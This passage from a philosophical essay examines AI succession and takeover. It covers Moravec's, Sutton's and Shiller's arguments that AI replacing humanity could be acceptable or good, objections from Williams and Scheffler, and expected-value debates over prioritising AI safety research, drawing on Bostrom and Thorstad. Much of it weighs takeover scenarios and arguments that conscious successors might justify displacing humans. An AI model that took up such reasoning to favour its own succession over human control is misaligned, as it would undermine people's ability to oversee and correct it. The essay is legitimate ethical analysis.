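The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early case for replacement in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He reasoned that genes defined our ancestors almost completely, but that humans also depend on a growing stock of culture stored in brains, libraries and computers. Culture has so far needed people to keep it going, but once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, it can pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec also thought genes served our minds badly, because our genes survive in our children while much of what we learn dies with us.

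*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) predicted robots with the brainpower of a reptile in the 2000s and robots that reason like humans in the 2030s. By then, Moravec wrote, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. In a 1995 Wired interview, held in Elon University's collection of predictions, he spoke of building "robot children" suited to new conditions.

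Being replaced by AI could differ from being succeeded by one's children. Most parents are glad when their children outdo them, and nobody calls it a catastrophe when children inherit. But children normally inherit after their parents have died, and they want and feel much the same kinds of things as their parents did. A machine might have no interest in any of the books humans have written, even if it stored all of them.

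Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is also proud of the machines, but because he sees them as part of a new stage of the universe. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes four stages: stars, planets, life and designed entities. Plants, animals and people can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can produce an intelligent child, for instance, though nobody yet knows how intelligence works. Designers who understood intelligence could change it in new ways and at different speeds, and the AI systems they built could design others. Sutton says people can choose whether to see these systems as their offspring or as strangers.

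He also thinks people have less to lose than they imagine. Most have no influence over nuclear weapons and little over their own governments, and he considers the present state of the world pretty bad. He warns against feeling entitled to a good future just because humans were here first.

Patel replies that the Nazis were human too, yet people would be alarmed at handing power to a generation of them. Calling AI successors family therefore doesn't settle whether to trust them. Similarly, a Russian in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar had good reason to ask what would replace him.

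Daniel Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future. He has interviewed researchers about what such a being would be like. Sutton appeared in the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. In a later episode, Carlsmith described a wiser civilisation instead of a single being, with AI as a set of tools to help people think more clearly. Faggella's position is more cautious than Moravec's because "worthy" implies that some successors should not take over, but the word is no help in recognising a worthy one in advance.

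### Inevitable, permissible or desirable

Sutton argues that succession is inevitable. He says that no government or consensus controls how the world is run, and that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he argues, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power, so either AI or augmented humans will succeed us.

The last step has the same gap as the gorilla analogy, because people would design the machines and might be able to choose what the machines wanted. The conclusion is also less dramatic than it sounds, since the augmented humans could be people alive today with better brains. Even if AI were certain to replace humans in the end, that would not make replacement good. Everyone dies eventually, but people still care when and how, and murder is still wrong. If replacement were inevitable, people would at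 most have no duty to prevent it for ever, but they could still delay it or influence what the successors were like. Sutton agrees that some outcomes would be much better than others.

Towards the end of the interview, he adds that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. People cannot refuse a succession that nobody can prevent, and in his first step he denies that humanity has any organisation through which it could consent.

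What is permissible can also differ from what is desirable. It is permissible for a couple to have no children, but it doesn't follow that the world would be better if nobody had any. A world full of happy machines might be better than ours, but it could still be wrong to kill anybody to bring it about.

### How podcast guests argue about succession

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), the business-school researchers Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what people argue about the risks and effects of AI, using 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models first summarised what each guest said on the subject. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately broke the summaries into conclusions and their premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced the final one. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast,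 a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and filled in premises the speaker had left unstated.

This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. The models classified 106 of those as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral. Koçak and colleagues then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models classified 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs as incompatible and searched for the premises behind each disagreement. About 40 per cent of the premises they found were causal claims, about 26 per cent were forecasts and only 11 per cent were value judgements.

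Koçak and colleagues also grouped the chains of argument by the mechanism they relied on. On whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor, they counted 20 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones. The largest pessimistic group had seven chains, from six speakers. In these, AI reaches human level, people no longer have a necessary role, and AI becomes the dominant species, leaving people marginal or obsolete.

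Some optimists and pessimists make almost the same forecast. In four of the optimistic chains, AI carries life and the human legacy beyond Earth, even if biological humans die. In two of the pessimistic ones, machines outlast humans because they can hibernate and repair themselves. They seem to disagree mainly about whether this would be a consolation. Value judgements may therefore matter more in the debate about succession than the 11 per cent figure suggests, because that figure covers all of existential risk, including many arguments about whether people can control AI.

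The numbers are small, and podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts or the public. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable but does not test how the chains were grouped. Six speakers are enough to show that people are making the successor argument, but not to estimate how many believe it.

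### Shiller's case for stepping aside

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, makes the most explicit argument that humans *should* let AI replace them. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant quality of natural minds, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty, and to leave out human faults such as cruelty, irrational desires and the slow decay of old age.

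Shiller's moral premise is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this takes comparatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who will exist. He supports it with a more widely accepted duty not to gain a little when doing so would lower the well-being of future generations by much more. In his example of climate change, a policy of burning more fuel changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later suffer from it would not otherwise have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because it leads to lower well-being than another policy would, whoever the people are. Shiller sees no good way to condemn choosing the worse future without also having a reason to choose the better one.

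Shiller then points out that resources are finite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the land and energy needed for one human could support two artificial beings, and that the human's life is worth 60 while each of theirs would be worth 90. Each human then uses resources that could support lives worth 180 in total. He concludes that once such beings are possible, people should engineer human extinction to make room for them.

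The replacement Shiller proposes would be voluntary. Nobody would be forced or asked to commit suicide, and people would keep their right to have natural children. Each generation would have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. Shiller calls stepping aside "the good and decent thing" but doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong.

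He answers several objections. If some imperfection makes life better, designers could give the new beings the right amount of it, including flaws such as gambling problems. Medicine might improve humans instead, but he thinks starting from scratch would be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. If diversity matters, artificial beings could be more varied than people, and a few small human communities could remain. The new beings couldn't be natural, but he thinks treating naturalness as a chief virtue would be arbitrary.

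In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much. Many readers will take that as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. Shiller says a sceptic can treat the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, but should say which.

### Successors that feel nothing

Shiller's argument gives a reason to make room for AI successors only if they are conscious, because without experiences nothing would go well or badly for them. He accepts that it is very reasonable to say we could never know whether we had created a conscious mind. But he argues that we could, starting, like Chalmers, from artificial neurons that do what real ones do. He adds that people already attribute experience to animals because animals' behavior resembles ours and results from similar processes.

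That is decent support for machines closely modelled on brains, but much weaker support for language models, which learn from human writing and would talk fluently about pain whether or not they felt any. Such systems are currently more likely successors than artificial brains.

One might reply that people often act under uncertainty. With the same invented numbers, if $p$ is the probability that the successors are conscious, replacement has the higher expected value whenever

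$$180p > 60, \quad \text{that is, } p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If the probability that the AI successors would be conscious is 40 per cent, replacing humanity has an expected value of 72, compared with 60 for keeping it. Replacement therefore has the higher expected value, even though it would more likely than not leave a planet where nobody felt anything. In three chains from Koçak and colleagues' material, two speakers call the loss of every conscious mind a moral disaster, because value and meaning may depend on consciousness.

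The calculation leaves out the possibility of waiting. If life from Earth could last a million years, another century of research on consciousness would take 0.01 per cent of that time, and people might learn whether $p$ was close to 0 or to 1. Extinction can't be reversed if the successors turn out not to be conscious. Even a strict believer in maximising well-being should therefore want to know much more before accepting replacement, unless waiting carried large risks.

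### Successors with a taste for counting sand

Even if the successors are conscious, they might enjoy spending their time on something people consider worthless, such as counting grains of sand, in Bostrom's example. Shiller avoids this problem by assuming that designers choose what their creations are like. AI developers can't reliably do that today, so this assumption is at least as doubtful as his assumption about consciousness.

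People who accept the value-centred reading agree that only the value of the future matters, but they can disagree completely about whether a planet of blissful sand-counters has any value. Such a planet is a great success if pleasure is all that makes a life good, and a terrible waste if a good life also needs friendship, knowledge or achievement.

When Patel suggests giving AI "prosocial" values, Sutton asks whether there are any values everyone agrees on, and says children always develop some that seem strange to their grandparents. Patel answers that parents teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, even though they haven't settled what true morality is. This seems right, and it suggests a standard that people already apply to their own descendants. A grandmother may dislike her grandson's music and politics and still recognise that he has friends, keeps promises and cares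 when others suffer.

However, our biological descendants might not share our values either. People living 50,000 years from now could be as alien to us as any machine, especially if they enhanced themselves. Anyone who rejects AI successors only because their values would differ from ours has to be equally worried about human successors, or explain why it matters how the difference came about.

### The people already here

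A takeover could kill people who are alive now, or take away their homes and livelihoods. Moravec hints at this with the word "usurped", although he says little about how it would feel to the people concerned. They would suffer the same losses even if we chose to regard the machines as offspring, as Sutton suggests we may.

Shiller's version involves no killing or force, but even a peaceful replacement can put people under pressure. If artificial beings outbid humans for land and energy, couples may have no children because they can't afford to feed them. The human population would then dwindle just as Shiller imagines, without anyone ordering it or breaking a law. To call this voluntary, one would have to show that people could have had children if they had wanted to.

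The rights of living people are not enough to protect the species forever. If everyone freely decided to have no more children, no existing person would be killed or robbed, and children who are never conceived can't be wronged. Someone who still thinks this outcome would be bad, even if happy AI successors took humanity's place, needs a reason to value humanity's continuation itself.

### Loyalty to humanity

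Bernard Williams defends a preference for humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He was replying to philosophers such as Peter Singer, who call a preference for one's own species "speciesism" and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams denies that the universe has a point of view from which humans could matter or fail to matter. He argues that humans matter to humans, and that this is enough to give them reasons to favor their own species. If he is right, no one can accept Sutton's invitation to step aside from being human and take the universe's point of view, because the universe doesn't have one.

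Williams also argues that the comparison with racism is poor. A racist who has to justify himself usually claims that the people he dislikes are stupid or dangerous, because even he doesn't see their colour alone as a reason. But "It's a human being" does seem like a reason to pull somebody out of a river. Williams ends the essay by imagining benevolent, fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would go better without us, and he thinks the remaining question for a human is then "Which side are you on?"

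Many people have asked that question in defence of a side that deserved to lose, and a German in 1943 could have had good reason to hope for Germany's defeat. Williams's aliens are objectionable partly because they plan to remove people who have a right to be here, and someone with no ties to humanity could also object to that. His example would be a better test of loyalty if the aliens only asked humans to stop having children.

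Samuel Scheffler examines nearly that situation in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He imagines that everybody becomes infertile, so no one dies early but no one new is born. He thinks many of us would then see much less point in cancer research, political reform and perhaps even writing novels. This suggests that we rely on the existence of future strangers more than we realise. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, so people who value humanity and its traditions have a reason to want them to continue.

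Shiller's plan adds artificial successors to Scheffler's infertility story, which changes it considerably. The successors might still value a mathematician's work, although a cancer researcher's would be wasted on beings that can't get cancer. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher accepts that our lives could be more meaningful if other lives continue after them, and for that reason argues for creating artificial beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people a reason to want successors who care about the same things they do. It gives them a reason to want those successors to be *Homo sapiens* only if machines couldn't care about those things, or if people love humanity itself as they love a particular friend.

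### Whether this is prejudice

Shiller expects such resistance and attributes it to bias. He says that people are attached to their own existence, and that such attachments are known to bias people towards their own sex, race or species. The comparison is uncomfortable because racists have also complained that others will replace them, and some insist that they wish those others no harm.

The charge succeeds against some forms of partiality. If conscious AI systems already existed, being human would not entitle anyone to torture them or switch them off for convenience. The charge also succeeds against the claim that a good life is worth less because it runs on silicon, and Shiller and Bostrom are both persuasive on this point.

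The comparison with racism works much less well as an objection to wanting humanity to continue. A Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive without thinking less of people who speak Portuguese. She would be wrong to stop them from having children, but teaching Welsh to her own children does them no harm. The racist's complaint is different because it typically relies on false beliefs about other people, and because he wants to restrict the lives of neighbours who have as much right to be there as he does. Artificial beings that nobody has yet created have no lives to restrict, so declining to create them deprives no one of anything.

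People also commonly accept partiality in having children. Suppose a couple learned that the money they would spend on raising a child could instead enable two strangers to raise happier children. Few people would say the couple had to give the money up, and fewer would call them bigots for wanting a child of their own. Shiller would presumably agree, since he would let people keep their right to reproduce. His conclusion is about what would be impartially good, while Williams and Scheffler explain what humans have reason to want. One can therefore consistently hold that a world of well-made artificial beings would be better than ours and that humans may decline to make way for it.

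Love of one's own kind would probably not be a sufficient reason to keep humanity going if doing so required the permanent misery of billions of conscious machines.

### Inheritance and conquest

The human-centred and value-centred readings agree on many cases. Both normally count replacement by successors that feel nothing as a catastrophe, even if everyone consented, because the planet would be just as empty if people had consented in the mistaken belief that their successors were conscious. Both also condemn a conquest by conscious beings whose lives turn out to be miserable.

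They differ when the successors would live well, since the value-centred reading might not count even a conquest by such beings as an existential catastrophe. But force is evidence about character. Suppose there is an even chance beforehand that a given set of successors would have decent values, and that decent ones would seize power 5 per cent of the time and others 50 per cent. After a violent seizure, the chance that the successors are decent is

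$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

Someone who cares only about the value of the future would therefore usually have good reason to fear a conquest, even though Torres's scenario of happy religious uploads remains possible.

Peaceful inheritance by flourishing successors is the outcome a value-centred philosopher can welcome without embarrassment. Under the human-centred reading, strictly applied, the disappearance of humans is still a catastrophe. But people who hold that reading mainly because they care about self-determination, as Christiano seems to, might accept an ending that humans had freely chosen and could have called off at any time.

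Almost everybody would have to agree to such an ending, generation after generation. If 99 per cent of today's eight billion or so people had no children, and the remaining 80 million and their descendants had three per couple, the population would grow by half in each generation. After 12 generations, or roughly 350 years, there would be over 10 billion humans. The successors would then have to share the Earth with them or stop them from having children, which would mean taking the Earth by force rather than inheriting it.

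## From the value of the future to priority for safety research

If the future could be very long and good, even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing it might do more good than anything else an altruist could do. People who accept this often conclude that making AI safe should come before most other good causes. On the value-centred reading, the loss from a takeover also depends on what the successors did afterwards, which the usual calculation leaves out.

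### The argument for priority

The argument runs like this:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than the present.
2. An existential catastrophe would lose that future permanently.
3. The risk of such a catastrophe from AI is substantial.
4. Few people work on reducing it.
5. Research can reduce it.
6. So anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should give safety research priority.

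80,000 Hours argues in *The case for reducing existential risks* that a civilisation will have the chance to solve its other problems only if it survives. Derek Parfit made the same point by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

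If estimates like Carlsmith's and Christiano's are anywhere near right, the risk is substantial. Few people work on reducing it, which matters because the first researchers in a field can usually take the most promising ideas, leaving less promising ones for those who join later. This part of the argument gets weaker as the field grows.

### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known version with numbers comes from Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, the number of future lives is

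$$\frac{10^9 \text{ people} \times 10^9 \text{ years}}{100 \text{ years per life}} = 10^{16}$$

Now suppose that some action lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is $10^{-8}$. In expectation it saves

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8 \text{ lives}$$

So an action whose effect nobody could measure would be worth as much as saving 100 million people. If we count only the eight billion or so people alive today, it would be worth as much as saving 80.

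Bostrom thinks $10^{16}$ is conservative, because it ignores space travel and minds that run on computers. Counting those, he gets at least $10^{52}$ lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would save $10^{30}$ lives in expectation. (Bostrom gives a figure equivalent to $10^{20}$, but his own numbers multiply to $10^{30}$.)

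He explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists.

The calculation leads him to maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without existential catastrophe. He intends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepts that there are other moral ends. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since no action can rule out imminent extinction, maximin implies that everyone should enjoy themselves while they can.

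Maxipok applies to all existential risks, so it favours AI safety research only if that research lowers total existential risk by more than the same money and talent would elsewhere. In 2013, Bostrom thought the most cost-effective step might be to fund analysis of a wide range of existential risks.

### Adding the successors

Bostrom's calculation treats every catastrophe as a total loss, but AI successors might have good lives. Let $s$ be the share of the value of the human future that they would realise on average. Preventing their takeover then saves only the remaining $1 - s$. If $N$ is the number of future lives at stake and $\delta$ is the cut in the probability of takeover, the benefit is

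$$N \times \delta \times (1 - s)$$

| Share of the value that successors would realise ($s$) | Value of cutting takeover risk by $10^{-8}$, in human lives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 50 million |
| 0.9 | 10 million |

Even if successors realised nine-tenths of the value, safety research would still look far better than ordinary charity. To bring the figure down to 1,000 lives, $s$ would have to be 0.99999, and nobody could be that confident about beings that don't exist yet.

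The adjustment matters much more for choosing between existential risks. An engineered pandemic that killed everybody would leave no successors, at least for a very long time. Suppose that a million dollars spent on AI safety cuts the risk of takeover by three times as much as the same money spent on biosecurity cuts the risk of extinction by pandemic. AI safety then does 1.5 times as much good as biosecurity if $s$ is 0.5, the same amount if $s$ is two-thirds, and only 0.3 times as much if $s$ is 0.9, in which case an altruist should work on pandemics.

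$s$ could also be less than 0 or greater than 1. If Shiller is right that artificial beings could live better than people on the same resources, $s$ might be greater than 1, and preventing a peaceful replacement would make the world worse. If the successors were miserable, $s$ would be negative, and preventing their takeover would be worth more than Bostrom's figure.

Research can also raise $s$ by making whatever AI systems take over kinder or more likely to be conscious. Suppose the probability of takeover is 10 per cent and $s$ is 0.5. Raising $s$ to 0.6 adds 1 per cent of the value of the human future, as much as lowering the probability of takeover to 8 per cent would.

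Maxipok handles this kind of improvement badly, because it counts an outcome as either OK or not. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the general problem with a choice about bioterrorism. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. Maxipok favours the world government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99 to 95 per cent of what a safe and free future would be worth.

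Maxipok would be roughly the right rule if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or close to worthless, because little would then matter except which of the two kinds came about. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what was good and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it. The same could be true of an AI that took over, so there is no obvious reason for $s$ to be close to 0 or 1.

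On the human-centred reading, the successors' happiness does nothing to make up for the loss of humans, so preventing a takeover is worth the full amount whatever $s$ is. But safety research that makes AI a better successor without making a takeover less likely is worth nothing on this reading. Research that makes AI more trustworthy could even do harm if it encouraged people to hand over their decisions sooner, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

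The size of the stakes may change as well. Someone who cares about biological humans can use $10^{16}$ but not $10^{52}$, since most of the people counted in the larger estimate would be software. A person who loves humanity the way one might love a friend or a language may not think that losing it gets worse in proportion to the number of people who would have lived. They could still strongly want to prevent a takeover without accepting any of these calculations.

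### Whether a dangerous future is worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future lives count in full but objects to how the value of reducing existential risk is calculated. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), he points out that a long future requires humanity to survive every century, not just this one. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many of those most worried about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this century.

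Suppose that a billion people live in each century and that the risk per century is always $r$. The expected number of future lives is then

$$10^9 \times \frac{1 - r}{r}$$

If $r$ is 20 per cent, this comes to 4 billion lives instead of $10^{16}$. People today also have little influence over dangers a thousand centuries away, so Thorstad thinks it makes more sense to value a cut in *this* century's risk. On his model, a cut of $\delta$ saves $10^9 \times \delta / r$ lives. The last column below shows the result for Bostrom's cut of $10^{-8}$.

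| Risk per century | Expected future lives | Lives saved by Bostrom's cut, made this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 billion | 50 |
| 1% | About 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1 trillion | 10,000 |

Pessimism therefore weakens the case for priority. The more dangerous the centuries ahead, the less it helps to get through this one.

Thorstad applied both corrections to a well-known cost estimate for preventing biological catastrophes. On the most favourable of its three models, the original cost was between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life. After the corrections, with a background risk of 20 per cent per century, it was between $250 and $1,000. He estimates that the best global health charities can provide a year of life for about $100.

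He also doubts that there will be a billion people in every century. Women in most rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without any catastrophe.

The population argument is the weaker of the two, because it projects present habits over many centuries. It also leaves out digital minds, as Thorstad acknowledges, and Bostrom's uploads could reproduce easily.

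The usual reply to the argument about risk is that we live in a "time of perils", in which the danger is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect this. People who had settled many planets could not all die in one disaster, a civilisation with mature technology would have few dangerous inventions left to make, and superintelligent advisers would help it foresee dangers. If the risk fell to zero after this century, Bostrom's cut would again save 100 million lives. Even a 1 per cent chance of the risk falling in this way would make the cut worth a million lives.

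However, the risk would have to fall a very long way. Cutting it from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent per century would be a wonderful achievement, but the table shows that this would leave only one ten-thousandth of Bostrom's figure. The priority argument therefore depends on a decent chance of near-perfect safety for millions of centuries. AI makes this more credible, since a well-designed superintelligence might provide that safety, but it is still a much bolder claim than saying that the future could be long.

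### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Multiplying a huge number by a tiny one can justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger asks for money that would otherwise save a million children, and says he will use it to secure a future of $10^{52}$ lives. Even if the chance that he is right is only $10^{-40}$, the expected gain is a trillion lives. Most people would still keep the money for the children. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value, however small the probability of success.

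One way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a society of 100 billion people, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace. Hardly anyone would give up that society for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better, however much better, and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If value has a limit, some probabilities are too small to justify a sacrifice, no matter how good the possible outcome.

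A limit on value also tends to raise $s$. If 100 billion happy humans would come close to the highest possible value, so might 100 billion happy machines, and very little value would be lost if such machines took over. Someone who uses bounded value to avoid fanaticism should then be less worried about humans being replaced by conscious, flourishing machines.

Defenders of safety research can fairly reply that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. The chance that AI will disempower humanity might be 5 or 10 per cent, and a whole research field might lower it by one percentage point. If the field had 10,000 researchers, each would on average have lowered the chance by one in a million. A voter in a large election also has a very small chance of changing the result, and few people think voting is fanatical for that reason.

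This works if the estimate for the field is sound. But nobody has records of earlier takeovers to learn from, the way pollsters learn from past elections. A figure such as $10^{-8}$ for the effect of one research project is not a measurement. The true effect could be a thousand times smaller, or the project could even increase the risk.

### Whether safety research makes people safer

Suppose a project has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by $10^{-8}$ and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by as much. By Bostrom's arithmetic, it saves two million lives in expectation. If the percentages are reversed, it loses two million lives in expectation. Astronomical stakes increase the harm from mistakes as much as the benefit from successes, so it isn't enough for research to aim at safety.

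Safety research could backfire by making AI more useful. The training method that Christiano helped invent made language models follow instructions better but also made chatbots a commercial success.

Safety research could also change how much risk companies are willing to run. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be right for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company will launch an AGI as soon as the chance of disaster falls to 5 per cent. Better safety methods may only let it launch a year earlier, still at 5 per cent. Research could even raise the risk if it led a company to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

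The offset probably isn't complete, because safety methods that work quickly and cheaply make it worthwhile to wait a little longer for a much lower risk. The objection is a good reason to favour research that helps companies and governments detect danger and refuse a launch, rather than research that mainly makes products behave better. It doesn't show that safety research as a whole is useless.

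### Values in the definition

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the concept of existential risk itself. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value instead of as human extinction, and it measures that value by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions (longtermists hold that the effects of present choices on the far future matter most). Cremer and Kemp say that most people don't share these values and that it is undemocratic for a field that speaks of humanity as a whole to rely on them, especially because the approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

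Bostrom's definitions give them some support, since they count even a contented society as a catastrophe if it never develops advanced technology.

Bostrom admits that the concept of existential catastrophe is partly evaluative, but he denies that such a catastrophe is bad by definition. He thinks one could be good in unusual cases, for instance if it prevented a worse one. He also argues that if nobody yet knows what the best future would be, people should keep their options open and improve their ability to choose well later. He thinks people with different values could share this goal.

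This answers part of the charge, because keeping options open appeals to nearly everybody when the alternative is that a machine kills them or takes away their say. It appeals less to those who want to close some options for good, such as posthumanity. People can also agree that a takeover would be terrible without agreeing that preventing one should come before feeding people now. That ranking depends on the astronomical numbers, which rest on the assumptions that Cremer and Kemp say most people reject.

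In the 2021 first version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp also suggested that existing approaches might increase harm, and wanted researchers to account for the dangers of exceptional measures against catastrophe. A government that believed $10^{16}$ lives were at stake could cite that number to excuse almost any emergency power. Bostrom acknowledges a similar danger in a singleton.

### People who may never exist

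On a person-affecting view, someone who never comes into existence has lost nothing, so the $10^{16}$ future lives don't count. A takeover would still be terrible for the people alive at the time, but Bostrom's cut in risk would be worth 80 lives rather than 100 million. Thorstad remarks that this sort of objection, unlike most others, could succeed even if the number of future lives is astronomical.

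Bostrom points out that one can care about the future without adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes science, art, the search for a more just society and the traditions people grew up in. In his view, people owe this project some loyalty, as they do their own plans, and an existential catastrophe would end or curtail it. Like Scheffler's argument, this view favours successors who would carry on what humans have begun.

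Loyalty of this kind supports spending something on preventing extinction, but it gives no measure of how much that matters, so it can't show that cutting the risk by $10^{-8}$ should take precedence over a malaria programme.

### The case from people now alive

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2023) that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes such as nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even without considering the distant future. They think democratic governments can't use the longtermist argument to guide their policy because it "overshoots", implying that humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation has to make extreme sacrifices.

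The argument justifies far too much spending. American regulators value the prevention of one death at $10 million or more. If a government valued future lives at $10 million each, it should be willing to pay up to a thousand trillion dollars for Bostrom's $10^{-8}$ reduction in existential risk, several times what the world produces in a year.

A rough calculation in the spirit of Shulman and Thornley's argument gives a much more usable answer. The United States has about 340 million people. A programme that lowered the chance of all of them dying by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent 340,000 deaths in expectation, and would be worth up to

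$$340{,}000 \times \$10 \text{ million} = \$3.4 \text{ trillion}$$

For Bostrom's much smaller cut, the limit is $34 million. A government can check whether projects are likely to meet such a standard, reject those that aren't, and defend the result to taxpayers who care mostly about themselves and their families.

This method doesn't need the successor adjustment, because the happiness of machines that replace us wouldn't reduce the number of Americans killed. It also doesn't depend on how long humanity would have lasted or whether merely possible people count. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about unrepresentative values is much weaker here too, since governments use the same method for roads and medicines.

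A calculation based on deaths still depends on the risk being real and on research being able to reduce it. It supports a large budget for safety research but doesn't put that research above everything else. It also leaves out part of what people fear. If a takeover killed nobody, or people gradually lost their influence but stayed comfortable, the calculation would show no loss, though on the human-centred reading either outcome could be an existential catastrophe.

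### The deaths that AI might prevent

Counting only people now alive can also give a reason to develop superintelligence sooner. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. Bostrom touched on this argument in his 2014 book, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*. He discusses it fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which sets aside future generations. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to risk an operation.

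He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeded, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying in any year is so low that it corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching gives people longer lives on average whenever

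$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{that is, } x < 97.1\%$$

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

In a more realistic model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent now and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, an improvement of one part in 40. But about one person in 40 dies during that year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, a year's research raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, and the best delay is more than nine years. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

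| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

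The results depend a good deal on the assumptions. If people care 3 per cent less about each further year in the future, the 14.3 years in the table become about 76. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the system itself to study. He therefore often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by driving the work underground or by letting computer hardware improve until AI advances suddenly.

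Although the paper argues against long delays, safety research is extremely valuable in its model. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and the best delay in each case, raising the pace of research from 10 to 50 per cent a year increases the average person's remaining life expectancy from about 910 to about 1,230 years. On these assumptions, even someone who cares only about people alive today should want much more safety research.

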